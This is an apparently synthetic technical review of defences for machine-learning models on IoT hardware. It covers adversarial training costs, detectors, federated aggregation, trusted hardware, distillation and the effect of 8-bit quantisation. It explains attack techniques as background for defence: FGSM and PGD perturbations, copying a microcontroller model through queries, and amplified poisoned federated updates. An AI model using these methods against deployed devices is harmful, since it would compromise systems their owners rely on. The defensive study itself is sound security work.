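# Defending AI on Internet of Things devices: what adversarial training, detectors, federated defences and trusted hardware cost, and where each fits

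## What must be protected, and what can IoT devices spare for it?

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of physical objects with sensors, a processor and a network connection, such as thermostats, doorbells, water meters and factory machines. When these devices run machine-learning models or feed data to them, the combination is called Artificial Intelligence of Things (AIoT). Examples include a doorbell that recognises a person and a sensor that listens to a motor for signs of a failing bearing. The models are mostly neural networks, which are functions with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers (weights) that training fits to examples. Attackers can fool such a model with crafted inputs, corrupt it during training, copy it, or tamper with the device that runs it. Researchers developed most of the defences on servers, and a chip that must run for years on one battery has little energy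 to spare for them.

### Four tiers of hardware

A typical system has four tiers. In a factory, for example, a microcontroller on each motor classifies the motor's vibrations. A microcontroller is a single cheap chip with a small memory and no full operating system. A camera above the production line contains an edge device, a small computer that runs Linux. Both send results to a gateway, a stronger machine in the same building that connects many devices to the wider network. The gateway forwards the results to the cloud, where servers store past results and train new models.

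The nRF54L15, a wireless chip for battery-powered products, is a current microcontroller. The benchmark figures in Nordic Semiconductor's *nRF54L15 System-on-Chip* imply that it draws about 8 milliwatts (mW) while computing and 2 to 9 microwatts while asleep. The datasheet, Nordic Semiconductor's *nRF54L15*, lists link speeds of 250 kilobits per second for the radio standard used by the smart-home networks Zigbee and Thread, up to 2 megabits per second for Bluetooth Low Energy, and 4 megabits per second for a proprietary mode.

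One tier up, Raspberry Pi (2026) sells the Compute Module 5, a bare computer that manufacturers build into their own products, from $67.50. The next tier has about as much memory. Advantech's *AIR-021* (2026), an industrial computer that can serve as a gateway, has 16 GB, the same as the largest Compute Module. Its advantage is a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Its main processor runs at up to 2 GHz, according to NVIDIA, which makes the module inside. Lantronix's *SmartEDGE*, which is labelled a gateway, has 8 GB or less but adds a cellular modem and translates between industrial protocols. In the cloud, one NVIDIA DGX Rubin NVL8 server has eight GPUs and network links of 800 gigabits per second, according to NVIDIA's *Key Components of DGX SuperPOD*.

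| Tier | Product | Memory | Processor | Power | Link speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller | nRF54L15 | 256 KB | 128 MHz | about 8 mW computing, 10–14 mW for the radio | 250 kbit/s to 4 Mbit/s |
| Edge device | Compute Module 5 | 2–16 GB | 2.4 GHz, four cores | supply of up to 25 W | 1 Gbit/s |
| Gateway | AIR-021, 16 GB version | 16 GB | 2 GHz, eight cores, plus a GPU | 13 W idle, 47 W at full load | 2.5 Gbit/s |
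| Cloud server | DGX Rubin NVL8 | 2.3 TB on the GPUs | eight GPUs, 140 thousand trillion 8-bit operations per second in training | about 24 kW | 800 Gbit/s |

Memory grows about nine million times from the top row to the bottom, and power about three million times. For defences, the most important step is from microcontroller to edge device, where memory grows at least 8,000-fold. A colour picture of 96 by 96 pixels, at one byte per value, fills a tenth of the nRF54L15's working memory. The chip's 1.5 MB of permanent storage has room for fewer than 400,000 weights at the usual 32 bits each. Developers therefore quantise the model, storing its numbers with fewer bits. At 8 bits, four times as many weights fit.

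Radio traffic also takes a lot of time and energy. Sending one megabyte over a 250-kilobit-per-second link takes at least 32 seconds, and in that time the nRF54L15's transmitter uses about as much energy as its processor does in a minute of computing.

The gap between servers and small devices is unlikely to close soon. NVIDIA's servers went from 14.5 kW in the earlier DGX B300 to about 24 kW, while Bormann (2026) observes in *Terminology for Constrained-Node Networks*, an Internet Engineering Task Force draft, that makers of small chips tend to use technical progress to reduce price and power use. Microcontrollers also vary widely. STMicroelectronics' *STM32N647A0* has 4.2 MB of memory, an 800 MHz processor and a built-in accelerator for neural networks. Bormann's Class 0 covers chips with far less than 10 KB of memory, most of which cannot maintain a secure Internet connection on their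 own. A claim that a defence "runs on a microcontroller" is therefore of little use unless it names the chip.

### What "heterogeneous" means

Papers on IoT security routinely call these systems heterogeneous. The word covers at least five different problems, and a defence that handles one can fail on another.

Microcontrollers have less memory than larger processors and lack the memory management unit that those processors use to keep programs apart. They also use their own form of quantisation. Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, warn that a network quantised for a microcontroller differs in structure and parameters from one quantised for a GPU. Good results on a quantised GPU model must therefore be retested on the microcontroller.

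The data also differ between devices. A sensor on a pump records different vibrations from one on a fan, and two cameras of the same make film different streets. Researchers call such data non-IID, short for "not independent and identically distributed". Xu and Li (2026) add in *A Review of Adversarial Example Detection in IoT Sensor Networks* that the internal signals some defences rely on can vary with hardware model, firmware version, installation site and time. Behaviour that is normal on one device may therefore look like an attack on another.

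Bormann's classification covers network links from below 10 bits per second to well above a million. At 10 bits per second, a 150-byte message takes two minutes. Many devices also sleep most of the time and reconnect only when they have something to send, so a scheme that requires every device to answer at once will often miss some replies.

Even devices with identical chips can run software versions that are years apart. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (Sen and Dasgupta, 2026) describes firmware, the software built into a device, that stays unpatched for long periods and accumulates exploitable flaws.

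A device's age does not show whether it can be updated, since some old devices can receive updates but have been neglected, and some new ones can never be updated. Bormann's scale runs from F0, where the owner has to discard the device to upgrade it, through F1, where the device goes out of service and restarts, to F9, where applications change without a restart. An F0 device therefore keeps the defences it was sold with. *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) describes firmware updates as difficult or impossible for many embedded systems.

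### Attacks, from training to the finished device

Poisoning corrupts a model through its training data or the updates it learns from. Some poisoning only lowers accuracy, but a model with a backdoor behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in the input, and then makes the mistake the attacker wants. For example, an inspection camera with a backdoor might pass any part that carries a small yellow sticker. Costa and Pinto found in 2024 that microcontrollers were used almost only to run models, and that training on them was still at an early research stage. Poisoning on these devices therefore mostly comes from elsewhere, through the collected data or the finished model.

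At prediction time the threat is the adversarial example, an input that somebody has altered on purpose so that the model gives a wrong answer. Let $f_\theta$ be a model with weights $\theta$, $x$ an input with correct answer $y$, and $\delta$ the alteration. Then $x' = x + \delta$ is an adversarial example if

$$f_\theta(x + \delta) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon .$$

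The second condition, the norm bound, is that no single value in the input may change by more than $\varepsilon$. A common choice for images is $\varepsilon = 8/255$, so each colour value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8, which people seldom notice.

To find a good $\delta$, the attacker uses the loss $L$, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step:

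$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether raising each input value increases or decreases the loss. FGSM moves every value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss.

Such small changes are enough because their effects can add up across many input values. Suppose a simple model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If every weight has size 0.01, the FGSM step shifts the total by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by about 0.02.

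Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the move in smaller steps of size $\alpha$:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x_t), y)\big)\Big).$$

The attack starts from $x$ or from a random point near it. After each step, the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ pulls every value back to within $\varepsilon$ of the original and into the valid range. Because PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, it can account for the nonlinearity of a real network, which a single step ignores. Ten steps require ten gradient computations, each a full forward and backward pass through the model.

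Both formulas need the gradient, so the attacker's knowledge of the model matters. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. "Gray-box" lies in between, but its meaning varies. Costa and Pinto use it for an attacker who sees the probability of each class but not the weights, while Xu and Li use it for any partial knowledge. An adaptive attacker designs the attack against the complete system, including its defence. Xu and Li want studies to go beyond these labels and state what the attacker can query and change, and what counts as success. Some attackers don't aim for a wrong classification, because causing many false alarms may serve them better.

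Copying a model gives a black-box attacker something close to white-box access. Huckelberry and colleagues demonstrated this on an 8-bit image classifier from a standard microcontroller benchmark. They submitted 50,000 pictures, recorded only the predicted classes, and trained a substitute on those labels. In their two test cases, the substitutes matched the originals on 82 to 84% of inputs. They used FGSM and PGD on the substitute, with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, to create adversarial images, then ran those images on the original. Its accuracy fell from 85.3% to 38.0%, a drop of 47 percentage points, compared with 20 points for the best gray-box attack in their comparison.

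The 50,000 queries are not much of an obstacle. At 30 frames per second, the limit of the boards' camera, they take a little under half an hour if the model keeps up. But the attacker had the advantage of temporary physical access to the device and pictures from the original model's training set. An attacker without such pictures would probably get a worse copy.

Many IoT devices are easier to reach than servers because they are mounted in public places, such as on lamp posts. Physical access also permits cruder attacks. Sen and Dasgupta list extracting cryptographic keys and installing malicious firmware, which can change sensor readings before they reach the model or bypass the model altogether. In *A Comprehensive Survey of AI Security Threats in IoT and Edge Cloud*, Cherappa, Cho and colleagues (2026) count privacy leakage as a further category, in which an attacker extracts confidential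 information from a model by querying it.

### Why physics and protocols limit the attacker

The norm bound comes from research on digital images, where an attacker can set every pixel. An attacker outside the device has to work through a sensor, and many perturbations that work in a file don't reach the model intact. A printed patch must fool the camera from several distances and angles and in changing light. A manipulated sound must still work after the room and the microphone have altered it, and a manipulated radio signal must withstand the noise and distortion of the channel.

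Attacks on network traffic must obey stricter rules. A model that looks for intrusions often sees summary figures such as the number of packets, the total bytes and the mean packet size. In a calculation, an attacker can raise the mean without changing the other two, but real traffic can't do this because the mean is the total bytes divided by the number of packets. The altered packets must also remain valid under the protocol, arrive in a workable order and still do the harm the attacker intended. Xu and Li found studies that change such figures directly and never check whether real traffic could produce them.

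The norm bound can therefore overstate or understate the attacker's power. It admits alterations that nobody could produce in the physical world, and it excludes the printed patch, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. Robustness at $8/255$ is evidence about one kind of attack, which may not be the relevant kind for a vibration sensor or a traffic monitor. These physical limits no longer apply once the attacker holds the device. Huckelberry and colleagues bypassed the camera and fed their pictures straight into the chip's interface. They suggest that a sticker on a number plate could later have the same effect from outside the device, but their digital experiment does not test that.

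### Four families of defence

Comparisons often line up adversarial training, detectors, federated defences and trusted hardware as if they solved one problem. They answer different attacks.

In adversarial training, the developer generates adversarial examples during training, usually with PGD, and teaches the model to answer them correctly. The extra computation is often several times that of ordinary training, but it happens before deployment, and the finished model needs no additional component on the device. Adversarial training does not make the model harder to steal.

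A detector also targets adversarial examples, but it leaves the model unchanged. It scores each input for signs of manipulation, and if the score exceeds a threshold, the system can reject the input, take a second reading, query the gateway or alert a person. Detectors range from simple filters to second neural networks, and all of them add some computation at prediction time. Their goal is easier than that of adversarial training, because they only have to recognise when a prediction is unreliable, not produce the right one. A worn sensor or a change in the weather can also trigger a detector.

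Federated defences address poisoning in federated learning, a way to train a shared model while the raw data stay on the devices. In each round a server sends the current weights to a number of devices, the clients. Client $k$ trains on its own $n_k$ examples and returns new weights $w^{k}_{t+1}$. In the basic version the server takes the average, weighted by the amount of data:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^{k}_{t+1}, \qquad n = \sum_k n_k .$$

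This arrangement protects data but exposes the model to poisoning. Among 100 clients with equal amounts of data, one attacker who multiplies a malicious change by 100 can shift the average by the full amount of that change. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. Secure aggregation protects privacy by using cryptography to show the server only the sum of the updates. The two conflict because secure aggregation hides the individual updates that the server would need to inspect for outliers. Non-IID data make attackers even harder to identify, since an honest client with unusual data can look like one.

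Trusted hardware is meant to prevent tampering and the theft of a model from memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of the processor whose code and data the rest of the system cannot read or change. Arm's TrustZone and Intel's SGX are the best-known designs. Secure boot checks the software's signature at start-up, and remote attestation gives a distant party hardware-backed proof of what the device is running. The nRF54L15 offers TrustZone, secure boot and tamper detectors, but Sen and Dasgupta note that many chips of its class lack full support for TEEs, and that some side-channel attacks get past the isolation. Even a perfect TEE would not stop adversarial examples from fooling the model inside, or stop an attacker from building a copy of the model by querying it.

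### A budget with six lines

A defence suits a deployment if it stops an attack that the deployment faces and needs no more than the hardware and its owner can spare. Xu and Li ask researchers to report delay, memory, energy and communication. Researchers should also report the computation for training and the upkeep over the years, although these burdens often fall outside the device.

| Line | What it counts | Typical unit |
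|---|---|---|
| Training computation | extra work to train or retrain the model, on whatever machine | GPU-hours |
| Prediction delay | extra time before an answer, in the worst case | milliseconds |
| Memory | extra working memory and storage on the device | kilobytes |
| Energy | extra energy per prediction, and per round if the device trains | millijoules |
| Communication | extra data the device sends and receives | kilobytes per day |
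| Upkeep | updates, new thresholds, key management, false alarms that staff must check | hours per year |

A defence fits a device only if $c_i \le b_i$ on all six lines, where $c_i$ is the amount the defence uses on line $i$ and $b_i$ is the amount the device can spare. A single total would hide a shortage on one line, because free memory cannot make up for an empty battery. If a defence doesn't fit, a designer can move work to another tier. Running a detector on the gateway frees memory and processor time on the sensor, but the sensor must then send its readings to the gateway, which uses radio energy, takes time and exposes the readings in transit.

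The tightest constraint differs between deployments. A motor sensor with a sealed battery has a fixed amount of energy for its whole life, so every extra millijoule per prediction shortens that life. A mains-powered camera that stops a robot arm has plenty of energy but perhaps only a few dozen milliseconds to react, so its worst-case delay matters far more than its average. For ten thousand water meters in cellars, maintenance may matter more than anything else, because a detector that needs a new threshold whenever conditions change is of little use on a meter that nobody can update.

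## What does adversarial training cost, and where should it be done?

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training examples small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even when an attacker alters each example in the worst permitted way:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

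Here $N$ is the number of training examples and $\delta_i$ is the alteration of example $i$. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem and the outer minimisation is the developer's. Solving the inner problem exactly is practical only for very small networks, so developers approximate it, usually with PGD.

### One training step

Kuang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *FGAA*, use a typical recipe. They train on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as birds, frogs and trucks. One training step handles a batch of 128 pictures:

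1. Attack the pictures with PGD: ten steps of 2/255 each from a random starting point, with $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Each step takes one run through the network (the forward pass) and one calculation back through its layers (the backward pass). The weights stay fixed.
2. Run the finished adversarial pictures through the network once more, compute the gradient for the weights, and update the weights.

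A developer can't prepare the adversarial pictures once in advance, because by the time the same originals come up again in training, the network's weights have changed, and so have the alterations that fool it. The developer therefore has to run the attack at every training step.

Ordinary training consists of item 2 alone, applied to unaltered pictures, with one forward and one backward pass per batch. PGD with $n$ steps adds $n$ more of each:

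$$T_{\text{adversarial}} \approx (n+1)\, T_{\text{ordinary}}.$$

With ten steps, a one-hour training job becomes about eleven hours.

That estimate is slightly pessimistic. *TinyTrain* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that training needs at least three times as much computation as prediction. Roughly a third goes to the forward pass, a third to the gradients for the layers' outputs and a third to the gradients for the weights. The attack steps can skip the weight gradients. If the three parts take equal time, PGD-10 takes (10 × 2 + 3) / 3, or about 7.7, times as long as ordinary training. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) puts the extra computation at an order of magnitude.

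### Why most microcontrollers cannot train at all

A network that only makes predictions can overwrite the output of one layer as soon as the next layers have used it. Training has to keep most of these outputs, the activations, because the backward pass needs them to compute gradients, as *MONET* (2026) explains. It also needs a gradient for every weight and, with the popular optimiser Adam, two running averages per weight. For a network with $P$ weights stored as 32-bit (4-byte) numbers, and $b$ pictures processed at once, the memory in bytes is roughly

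$$M_{\text{predict}} \approx 4P + A_{\text{peak}}, \qquad M_{\text{train}} \approx 16P + b\,A_{\text{all}},$$

where $A_{\text{peak}}$ is the most that the activations occupy at any one moment and $A_{\text{all}}$ is the total for all layers.

*On-Device Vision Training, Deployment, and Inference on a Thumb-Sized Microcontroller* (Ellis, 2026) gives figures from a real chip, an ESP32-S3 on a board that costs $15 to $40. The network has only 20,595 weights and distinguishes between a blank page, a cup and a pen. It needs about 235 KB of memory to predict and about 750 KB to train. Storing four numbers per weight takes up 330 KB of the training memory, and activations and working buffers take up most of the rest.

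The nRF54L15 from the first section has 256 KB of memory. Ellis's network would just fit for prediction, leaving almost no room for the radio software, but training it would need three times as much memory as the chip has. Ellis's board could train the network only because it has 8 MB of external memory. One training run of 20 passes through about 90 pictures took nine minutes and used 0.07 watt-hours. The network then classified about 67 to 78% of the held-out pictures correctly, but there were only nine.

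These figures are for training without an attack. PGD-10 would barely raise the peak memory, because each attack step can reuse the same buffers, but it would multiply the time and energy by eleven, from nine minutes to 99 and from 0.07 watt-hours to 0.77, which is more than a typical coin cell holds. Most microcontrollers therefore lack the memory to train even without an attack, and the added time and energy make adversarial training unattractive on many of the rest. *Decentor-V* (2025) adds that microcontrollers typically lack a unit for floating-point arithmetic, which training normally relies on.

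Larger networks widen the gap. Kwon and colleagues calculated that full training of MCUNet takes 906 MB of memory with 100 pictures at a time, even though the network was designed for microcontrollers. Their method updates only selected layers and channels, processes one picture at a time, and needs 0.89 MB for the backward pass. Much of that thousandfold reduction comes from the smaller batch, which full training could not use without a severe loss of accuracy. *BioTrain* (2026), a system that adapts models to signals from the wearer's body, also uses less than a megabyte of memory, and draws less than 50 mW of power.

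Training only the last few layers of a model saves computation because the backward pass can stop there. Adversarial training would lose part of that saving, since PGD needs the gradient at the input and the pass must therefore go through every layer. Kwon and colleagues trained only on ordinary examples, and they measured time and energy on two small Linux computers, not on a microcontroller.

### Training once on a server

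Adversarial training changes the values of the weights but not their number. If the model stays the same size, each prediction takes the same number of multiplications, memory and energy as before. In the six-line budget, the defence adds training computation but no prediction delay, memory or energy.

A server also needs to train the model only once for all the devices that receive it, whereas devices that trained their own models would each repeat the whole job. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10 with PGD in 7,027 seconds, a little under two hours. Spread over ten thousand water meters, that is 0.7 seconds of GPU time per meter, and a network small enough for a meter would normally need less. Each meter only has to receive the trained model. A model with 400,000 8-bit weights takes at least 13 seconds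 to send over a 250-kilobit-per-second link, but the meter would have to receive an ordinary model of that size anyway.

A gateway is a possible second choice when data must not leave a building. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that adversarially training ViT-B, an image model several times larger than ResNet-18, used at most 6.6 GiB of memory, which could fit on the 16 GB gateway described earlier. But 40 passes through CIFAR-10 would take 4.9 hours on an RTX 4090, a high-end desktop graphics card, and the gateway's GPU is much slower. Updating only some of the weights saved about 1 GiB and almost no time, because the program still computed all the gradients. When the data can't even leave the individual devices, the devices have to share the training, which creates other problems.

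### "Free" and "fast" adversarial training

In 2019 the multiplier was a serious obstacle even on servers. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) used a single backward pass to compute the gradients for both the input and the weights, which share much of their calculation. Their method repeats each batch $m$ times in a row, updating the weights and the perturbation together each time. It makes $1/m$ as many rounds through the data, so the total work stays close to that of ordinary training. They reported speeds 7 to 30 times those of other strong methods.

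Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) pointed out in *Fast is better than free* that the free method still needed over ten hours for CIFAR-10 and two days for ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, whereas ordinary training took minutes and hours respectively. Their "fast" alternative uses FGSM's single step again but starts from a random point near the original picture. It requires two passes per batch instead of eleven.

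Single-step training can fail through catastrophic overfitting. Pan recorded this in plain FGSM training, without the random start. Accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, and checkpoints at short intervals showed that the drop took about 75 batches. Meanwhile, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%, and the network remained robust to the FGSM attack used in training.

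The network had changed so that the single step no longer pointed towards harmful alterations. Pan compared the direction of the training attack with that of PGD, and their similarity fell from 0.82 to 0.00, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. From then on the training attack was harmless, so the network was in effect training on clean pictures. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) draws a parallel with backdoors, in which a network overfits to a trigger. In both accounts, a developer who tests only with the training attack will ship a defenceless model. Testing with a weak multi-step attack is no safer. In Pan's experiment, the network still scored 86% accuracy against a three-step PGD attack after the collapse.

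Researchers have proposed many remedies since 2020. *SORA* (2026) lists several, including random noise, step sizes that adapt during training, and starting points taken from earlier perturbations. For a long time nobody could compare them fairly, because studies used different networks, schedules and extra data. Pan and Yao reran more than twenty methods with the same networks and settings. The table gives some of their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four strong attacks.

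| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 116 min |
| PGD, averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 min |
| "Free" (2019) | 75.2% | 44.3% | 33 min |
| FGSM, no random start | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 min |
| "Fast", FGSM with random start (2020) | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 min |
| LIET, a single-step method (2025) | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 min |

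LIET comes within half a point of the best PGD result and takes 37% as long. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with larger pictures, it reached 19.9% robust accuracy in 3.2 hours, against 19.8% in 7.9 hours for PGD with averaged weights. The 2020 method is less dependable than LIET, with a standard deviation in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 5.3 points over three runs, compared with 0.15 for LIET. These figures make the unstable methods look slightly better than they are, because Pan and Yao kept the weights that did best against PGD-10 on held-out pictures, which could come from before a collapse.

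The improvement in the table that took the least extra time was keeping a running average of the weights during PGD training. It added about one minute and raised robust accuracy by six points, but lowered clean accuracy by three. Some shortcuts save time but use more memory. FGSM-PGI, which starts from perturbations found earlier in training, needed 18.6 GB of memory on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 4.5 GB for PGD.

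Pan's remedy for the collapse falls back on the running average of the weights. After every round, the program measures accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out pictures. If accuracy has dropped more than 8 points below the best value so far, it replaces the current weights with their average, which the collapse has not yet affected. Without this reset, half the runs collapsed. With it, the method averaged 50.45% robust accuracy over four runs on CIFAR-10, nearly the same as PGD with averaged weights, in 1.05 hours instead of about two.

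However, the reset is sensitive to its threshold. In one run, a threshold of 10 points instead of 8 triggered it one round too late, and the final robust accuracy was 7.9% instead of 50.6%. Pan also notes that four runs without a collapse do not rule out a true collapse rate as high as 53%, and that one collapsed run without the reset showed no warning on the held-out pictures. For a small IoT model that a company trains a few times a year, the shortcut saves perhaps an hour of GPU time per run, and PGD with averaged weights is the safer choice. The fast methods make more sense for large data sets or frequent retraining.

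### Lost accuracy on ordinary inputs

A server can do the adversarial training, but any loss of accuracy in the resulting model still affects the device that runs it. Kuang and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 94.2% to 83.6%, which almost tripled the error rate, from 5.8% to 16.4%. Accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 0 to 45.5%.

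Whether this is a good exchange depends on how often attacks occur and how much harm they do. Let $p$ be the share of inputs that an attacker alters, and let an error on an altered input cost $k$ times as much as an ordinary error. With these figures, adversarial training pays off if

$$45.5\,p\,k > 10.6\,(1-p).$$

If all errors are equally harmful, adversarial training reduces total harm only when an attacker alters more than 19% of all inputs. If the attacker alters 1%, an error under attack must be at least 23 times as harmful as an ordinary one. That may well be true for a lock that opens for the wrong face, but probably not for a sensor that sorts waste, where the training would cause extra errors every day, with or without an attacker.

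Developers can favour clean accuracy by using a common variant of the objective that mixes the loss on clean examples with the loss on adversarial ones, and giving the clean loss more weight. But Pan and Yao found that the single-step methods with the highest clean accuracy tended to have low robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, one method had 66.8% clean accuracy and 18.8% robust accuracy, while LIET had 50.5% and 26.6%.

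Kuang and colleagues tried to recover the lost accuracy, with AIoT systems in mind. They had noticed that adversarial pictures activate a network's internal features differently from clean ones, even after adversarial training. They therefore inserted two extra modules near the end of ResNet-18. Each module first makes its own classification from the features it receives. It then takes the weights that belong to the predicted class and multiplies the features by them one by one, so that features which matter little for that class shrink. During training the module uses the correct class instead of the predicted one. The loss combines the error of the network with the average error of its $\Gamma$ modules:

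$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{network}} + \frac{\lambda}{\Gamma}\sum_{\gamma=1}^{\Gamma} L_{\text{module }\gamma}, \qquad \lambda = 2,\; \Gamma = 2.$$

Adding the modules to the adversarially trained network raised clean accuracy from 83.6% to 86.2%, recovering about a quarter of what adversarial training had lost. Accuracy under the 20-step PGD attack rose from 45.5% to 62.2%, but when Kuang and colleagues aimed the same attack at the first module's output, accuracy fell to 40.9%, lower than without the modules. When they aimed it at the network's final output alone, accuracy rose to 92.3%, above the score on clean images. An attack that raises accuracy isn't working properly, which suggests that the modules do more to hide useful gradients from the attack than to remove weaknesses.

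The evidence for AIoT is also indirect. Kuang and colleagues call the extra computation at prediction time negligible, but they tested on standard image datasets and used no IoT hardware. They leave edge cameras and very small models for future work.

### Unfamiliar attacks and changing data

Adversarial training protects a model less well against attacks that differ from those used in training. One adversarially trained network that Kuang and colleagues used for comparison classified 48.9% of images correctly at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the attack strength used in training. Its accuracy fell to 16.6% at 16/255 and 2.5% at 32/255. A printed patch differs even more from the training examples. Developers can add patches to the training, but each further type of attack requires more computation and may reduce clean accuracy again.

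The data a device sees also change, for example when a camera gets a new view or a factory replaces its pumps. Kwon and colleagues tested MCUNet on nine image datasets unlike its original training data. It averaged 44.5% accuracy without retraining and 66.9% with full retraining. Most installed devices will see smaller changes than these, which involved new tasks with new classes, but the results show why a model may not stay useful for as long as the hardware lasts.

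Adversarial training multiplies the compute needed each time a model is retrained. A model that needs one GPU-hour of ordinary training each month uses 12 GPU-hours a year, or up to 132 with PGD-10. A company with a server can afford this. Delivering the new model is harder, and some devices can never receive it.

### Robustness in a small model

Prediction does take more resources if the robust model has to be larger. *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2025) describes a large and a compact model that recognise which of 11 modulation schemes a radio signal uses, a task in monitoring crowded frequency bands. The large model has 801,675 weights and the compact one 230,699. At 32 bits per weight, they would take up 3.2 MB and 0.9 MB, so only the compact model would fit into the nRF54L15's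 1.5 MB of storage.

The same adversarial training protected the compact model less than the large one. Under a PGD attack, the large model classified 63.1% of signals correctly after training, and the compact one 50.8%. The attacker's perturbation had one tenth of the power of the background noise, or about 1% of the power of the signal. Under weaker attacks, the large model was ahead by seven to eight percentage points.

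Robust distillation is a way to narrow that gap. A large "teacher" first goes through adversarial training, and a small "student" then learns from it as well as from the correct answers. Zhang and colleagues use transformers, networks that split the signal into pieces and compute how strongly each piece should draw on every other. These strengths form a table called an attention map. In each training step, the program creates adversarial signals with three PGD steps and feeds them to both models. It then adjusts the student to give the right answer and to produce attention maps like the teacher's:

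$$L = L_{\text{CE}}\big(S(x'), y\big) + \sum_{k=1}^{3}\lVert A_T^{k} - A_S^{1}\rVert_2 + \sum_{k=2}^{4}\lVert A_T^{k} - A_S^{2}\rVert_2 .$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss, and $S(x')$ is the student's output for the adversarial signal $x'$. $A_T^k$ is the attention map in layer $k$ of the four-layer teacher, and $A_S^1$ and $A_S^2$ are the maps in the student's two layers. The first student layer imitates teacher layers 1 to 3, and the second imitates layers 2 to 4.

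Under the strongest PGD attack tested, the student's accuracy was roughly 63%, level with the teacher's, with 29% of the teacher's weights. This was about 13 points higher than a compact model with plain adversarial training, and about 10 points higher than earlier distillation methods that copy only the teacher's outputs. On a second data set with simulated fading, the distortion a signal picks up on its way to the receiver, the student's advantage over plain adversarial training was 19.0 points for one type of fading and 9.6 for another.

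The server again does the extra work, training two models instead of one, and the device receives only the student. For IoT this is the more promising of the two results, because prediction needs fewer resources and the attacker had full knowledge of the student.

Zhang and colleagues tested only one task, with 1,000 signals per attack, and added the perturbations directly to the received samples, whereas a real attacker would have to transmit them. They ran the models on a desktop GPU and estimated computation from the number of weights, so the student's delay and energy use on a low-power device are unknown. Storing the student's weights at 8 bits would shrink it further, to about 231 KB, but would also change the weights that adversarial training had tuned.

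## Does adversarial training survive compression onto a microcontroller?

Developers train a robust model with 32-bit weights, but the copy on a microcontroller usually has 8-bit weights. Rounding shifts every weight slightly, so robustness measured on the server may not carry over to the chip. In tests so far, most of it did carry over at 8 bits, but those tests used weak attacks, and rounding can also make a fragile model look robust.

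### How rounding changes a perturbation

Eight bits can represent 256 different values. To quantise a number $x$, the software divides it by a fixed step size $s$, rounds the result to the nearest integer $q$ and stores that integer. The network then computes with $\hat{x}$ instead of $x$:

$$q = \mathrm{round}(x/s), \qquad \hat{x} = s\,q .$$

With $s = 0.01$ and integers from −128 to 127, the scheme covers values from −1.28 to 1.27. The value 0.503 becomes the integer 50, which stands for 0.50. If an attacker raises the value by 0.001, to 0.504, the integer is still 50 and the change disappears. If the attacker raises it by 0.004, to 0.507, the integer becomes 51 and the change grows to 0.01.

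Microcontroller software rounds each layer's output as well as the weights, so a perturbation can shrink or grow several times on its way through the network. The effect is simpler at the input, where a digital picture normally has 256 brightness levels already. If the model uses the same levels, rounding removes any change of less than half a level and turns a larger one into a whole number of levels. The standard attack strength of 8/255 allows changes of up to eight levels, so rounding the input barely weakens the attack.

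### Why an 8-bit model can look safer than it is

PGD needs gradients, and rounding turns a smooth function into a staircase. On the flat part of each step the gradient is zero, and at the jump between two steps it is undefined, as Huckelberry and colleagues explain. An attacker who sees only the model's scores can try to estimate the gradient from pairs of queries instead:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + h\,e_i) - f(x - h\,e_i)}{2h},$$

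where $h$ is a small number and $e_i$ changes only input value $i$. Rounding spoils this estimate too. Take the rounding function from the example above, with $h = 0.001$. At 0.500 both queries return 0.50, and the estimate is 0. At 0.505 they return 0.51 and 0.50, and the estimate is 0.01/0.002 = 5. Without rounding, it would be 1 in both places.

Researchers call this gradient masking. Adversarial examples still exist, but the usual way of finding them fails, so the model seems robust.

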